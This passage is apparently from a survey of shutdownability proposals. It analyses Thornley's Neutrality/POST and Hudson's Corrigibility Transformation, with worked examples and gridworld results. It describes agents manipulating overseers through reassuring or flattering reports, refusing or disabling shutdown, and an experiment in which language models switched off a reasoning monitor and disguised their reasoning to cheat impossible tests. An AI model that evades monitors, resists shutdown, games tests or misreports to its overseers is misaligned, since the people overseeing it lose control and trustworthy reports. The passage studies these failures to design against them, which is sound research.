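Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But to score well on that measure, an agent would have to choose the longer run every time, and an agent that prefers longer runs is liable to resist shutdown. Thornley discusses a case much like the tax example, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen, you'd be $10 better off not paying. But you should pay, because you would rather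 lose $10 than the windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standard.

This shows that the agent is consistent, but Thorstad's complaint is about what people get from it, and people would rather have the 402 coins. A better reply is that the coin-flipping happens only in environments where the agent can choose an exact length. In the real world, an agent with Neutrality+ works towards good results at every length but will not spend resources to run for longer. A user who wants it to recharge its battery could tell it to. If the agent cares about following instructions, recharging is then better at every length, including the short ones. This remedy works only if the agent's goals are roughly right, but if they were wrong, people would not want the extra output.

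Ignoring how likely each length is can also distort an agent's choices after someone has told it to stop. Suppose the agent now has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping at once, and an act would lose it 1 if it stops and gain it 2 if it keeps running. The act's expected value is about −1, but Neutrality+ adds the two outcomes without weighting them by probability, giving −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent takes it. Rubi Hudson, whose alternative appears below, objects that Thornley's approach treats tiny probabilities of surviving a shutdown command as certainties.

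### Persuasion that takes no extra effort

Neutrality deters an agent from persuading the overseer only if persuasion makes its results worse for at least one run length. A reassuring sentence may take no more effort than an impartial one. Neutrality then doesn't determine which the agent writes, and because an agent without a preference chooses at random, it would sometimes reassure the overseer. POST therefore protects the overseer least in the First Theorem's special state, where the agent gives up nothing by influencing the button. The theorem's conclusion that the agent will reliably prevent a press still doesn't apply, because the agent doesn't prefer running longer to stopping.

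A neutral agent, like an agent under utility indifference, won't spend an hour checking a suspected fault if the only benefit is that the overseer might shut the agent down.

The agent may also gain by changing which of its runs the overseer stops. Suppose the overseer will decide this evening whether to stop the agent. If they stop it, the agent gets 2 for its work so far. If they don't, the finished project will be worth 10 or 0 to the agent, with equal odds. If the overseer stops half the runs at random, the agent gets 2 in the short runs and an average of 5 in the long ones. But suppose the agent's reports lead the overseer to stop it exactly when the finished project would be worth 0. The agent still gets 2 in the short runs, but it now gets 10 in the long ones. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to persuade the overseer in this way, although the chance of being stopped is 50 per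 cent in both cases.

Soares and colleagues found the same effect, managing the news, in their reward scheme. It may be harmless when the agent and the overseer agree on what counts as a failing project. But a paperclip maximiser would use its reports to get itself stopped when it expected few paperclips and left running when it expected many, regardless of the danger to people.

If persuading the overseer takes a little effort, lowering every result by 1, plain Neutrality no longer determines whether the agent persuades, because the short runs are now worth 1 instead of 2. Under Neutrality+, the totals are 1 + 9 = 10 with persuasion and 2 + 5 = 7 without it, so the agent persuades. Thornley's proof that resisting is never worthwhile doesn't cover this case, because persuasion makes the long runs better.

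### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, first posted in October 2025) leaves the agent's preferences about time alone. It converts almost any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates, which can change its goal or shut it down. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates from its designers were guaranteed never to take effect. An agent with such a goal has no reason to influence whether the designers ask for an update.

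The construction has four steps:

1. The agent stops planning for future rewards. For each action, it immediately receives the total future reward that it predicts under the original goal. It still behaves as before, and it would still avoid an update, because the predictions are lower for actions that lead to one.
2. Every action comes with a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent carries it out. Refusing takes no effort, so the agent no longer gains by spending effort on preventing an update.
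3. Whichever it chooses, the agent receives the reward it predicts for the same action with refusal.
4. If it chooses to accept, it also gets a small bonus, δ.

The reward for an action a is therefore

reward = (predicted future reward if the agent does a and refuses updates) + δ if it accepts.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that is heading for a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, unless it first makes a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, the detour reduces this to 9, and the tile triggers a request 90 per cent of the time. With a δ of 1, the options are worth:

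| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept | 1 | 11 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and ignores the request. If the designers forced it to accept, it would press the button first. Under the new goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts the request, as the designers want.

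The bonus doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the agent gains nothing by causing one, which avoids the problem of agents seeking their own shutdown. Any positive δ works, because it raises the value of every accepting action equally and can't change which route is best. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't use the action to raise the reward by altering its goal or how it predicts rewards.

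Unlike the compensating reward that Holtman's agent receives when the button is pressed, the reward for accepting updates doesn't have to match the value of stopping exactly, and the designer doesn't have to estimate that value. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival for its own sake, and that the world responds to an agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. An extension penalises the agent for building other agents that don't accept updates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create such agents.

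### Gridworlds with two kinds of channel

The agent should accept updates from its designers but not from anyone who gains access to its controls. Hudson therefore distinguishes designated update channels from undesignated ones. A request signed by the operator might come through a designated channel, and a stranger's tampering through an undesignated one. The free choice to refuse covers only designated channels, so the agent keeps whatever reasons it had to guard against updates through the others.

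One experiment places a tile of each kind between the agent and its target, each with a 90 per cent chance of triggering shutdown and each with its own disabling button. The agent should disable the undesignated tile, walk over the designated one and accept shutdown if it comes. Hudson compared the new goal with four alternatives, training 64 agents of each kind. When both tiles were active, the outcomes at the designated tile were:

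| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Hudson's transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The tile triggers a request only 90 per cent of the time, so 89 per cent is close to perfect. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse prevented the request instead, which shows the danger of enforcing obedience without removing the incentive to disobey. When the designated tile was already off, every agent with the new goal reached the target.

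In another experiment, an agent gathers ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit that is under supervision, it usually receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit afterwards. Agents with standard training refused about 95 per cent of the updates. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit and also picked about a third less ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the new goal. When fruit was scarce, 74 per cent of the agents with the large reward received the update, compared with 95 per cent of those with the new goal. The large reward also led agents to pass over ripe fruit next to them and look for supervised fruit, which is a mild case of causing an update.

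Hudson's experiment with language models comes closer to influence by words. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo had to write code that passed impossible tests, so they could succeed only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the prompt stated that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning in 17 per cent of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, these figures fell to 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The models still cheated about as often, as expected, because the transformation changes an agent's response to oversight but not its goal.

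The models that disguised their reasoning tried to change the monitor's decision only through what they wrote. But the prompt instructed them to act as though they would disable the monitor without disabling it, so the fall from 73 to 1 per cent may show little more than that they followed this instruction. Almost all the disguising came from Kimi-K2.5, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat in all versions. Hudson expects that building the new goal into training would make the behaviour more robust, but this has not been tested.

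### Words under the new goal

Instead of pressing a disabling button, an agent might send a message that makes a shutdown request less likely. If writing the message takes any effort, the agent won't write it, just as it won't take the detour to the button. If it takes none, the agent is indifferent between writing it and not. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and advises designers to make sure that disrupting an update leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Designers can place a button some distance from the agent's route, but they can't easily make a comforting sentence harder to write than a worrying one.

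In the project example, the agent gains nothing by persuading the overseer to stop it after failures. Its reward for accepting the update is the value it predicts if it refuses, which includes the failed projects, so it averages 5 either way. This is an advantage over Neutrality, under which the agent separately evaluates the runs that the overseer allowed to continue.

However, refusal has to go unpunished in practice as well as in the design. Suppose the overseer requests shutdown half the time and would cut the agent's power if it refused. The agent would predict 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from refusing. A reassuring message that lowered the probability of a request to 0.3 would raise this to 7, so the agent would give up almost 2 to send it. The agent accepts every request, so the overseer never cuts the power, but its prediction is about what would happen if it refused. Taylor found a similar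 flaw in causal indifference, where the agent does better if people don't attack it when the button is stuck. The designers would have to convince the agent that nobody would react badly to a refusal, which is difficult if the agent knows how people tend to react.

The agent also has no reason to warn the overseer when the only benefit would be that the overseer stops it. Hudson suggests putting any duty to keep people informed into the original goal. The transformation preserves that duty, but designers would still have to describe good reporting correctly, and the transformation would preserve any mistake too.

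### Persuasion for other ends

Agents of either kind can still persuade people for other reasons. For example, Holtman's factory agent could write a flattering report to win a bigger budget. Suppose the budget raises the value of the agent's work from 10 to 12, and the report also lowers the probability of a shutdown request from 0.5 to 0.3. Under Hudson's reward, the flattering report is worth 12 + δ and an accurate one 10 + δ, so the agent writes the flattering one.

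A neutral agent makes the same choice if the bigger budget helps at every length. As a control, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes prompts in which influencing shutdown also improves the score at each length, so a neutral model should influence it.

Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and points to work on rewarding conservative behaviour as a possible remedy. Conservative rewards usually penalise large changes to what people or agents can do, but a misleading report can leave the overseer able to press the button while removing a reason to press it. A more direct protection would be to have different people decide on the agent's budget and on whether to stop it. Those who grant the budget would read the agent's reports, and the person who can stop it would rely on records that the agent didn't write.
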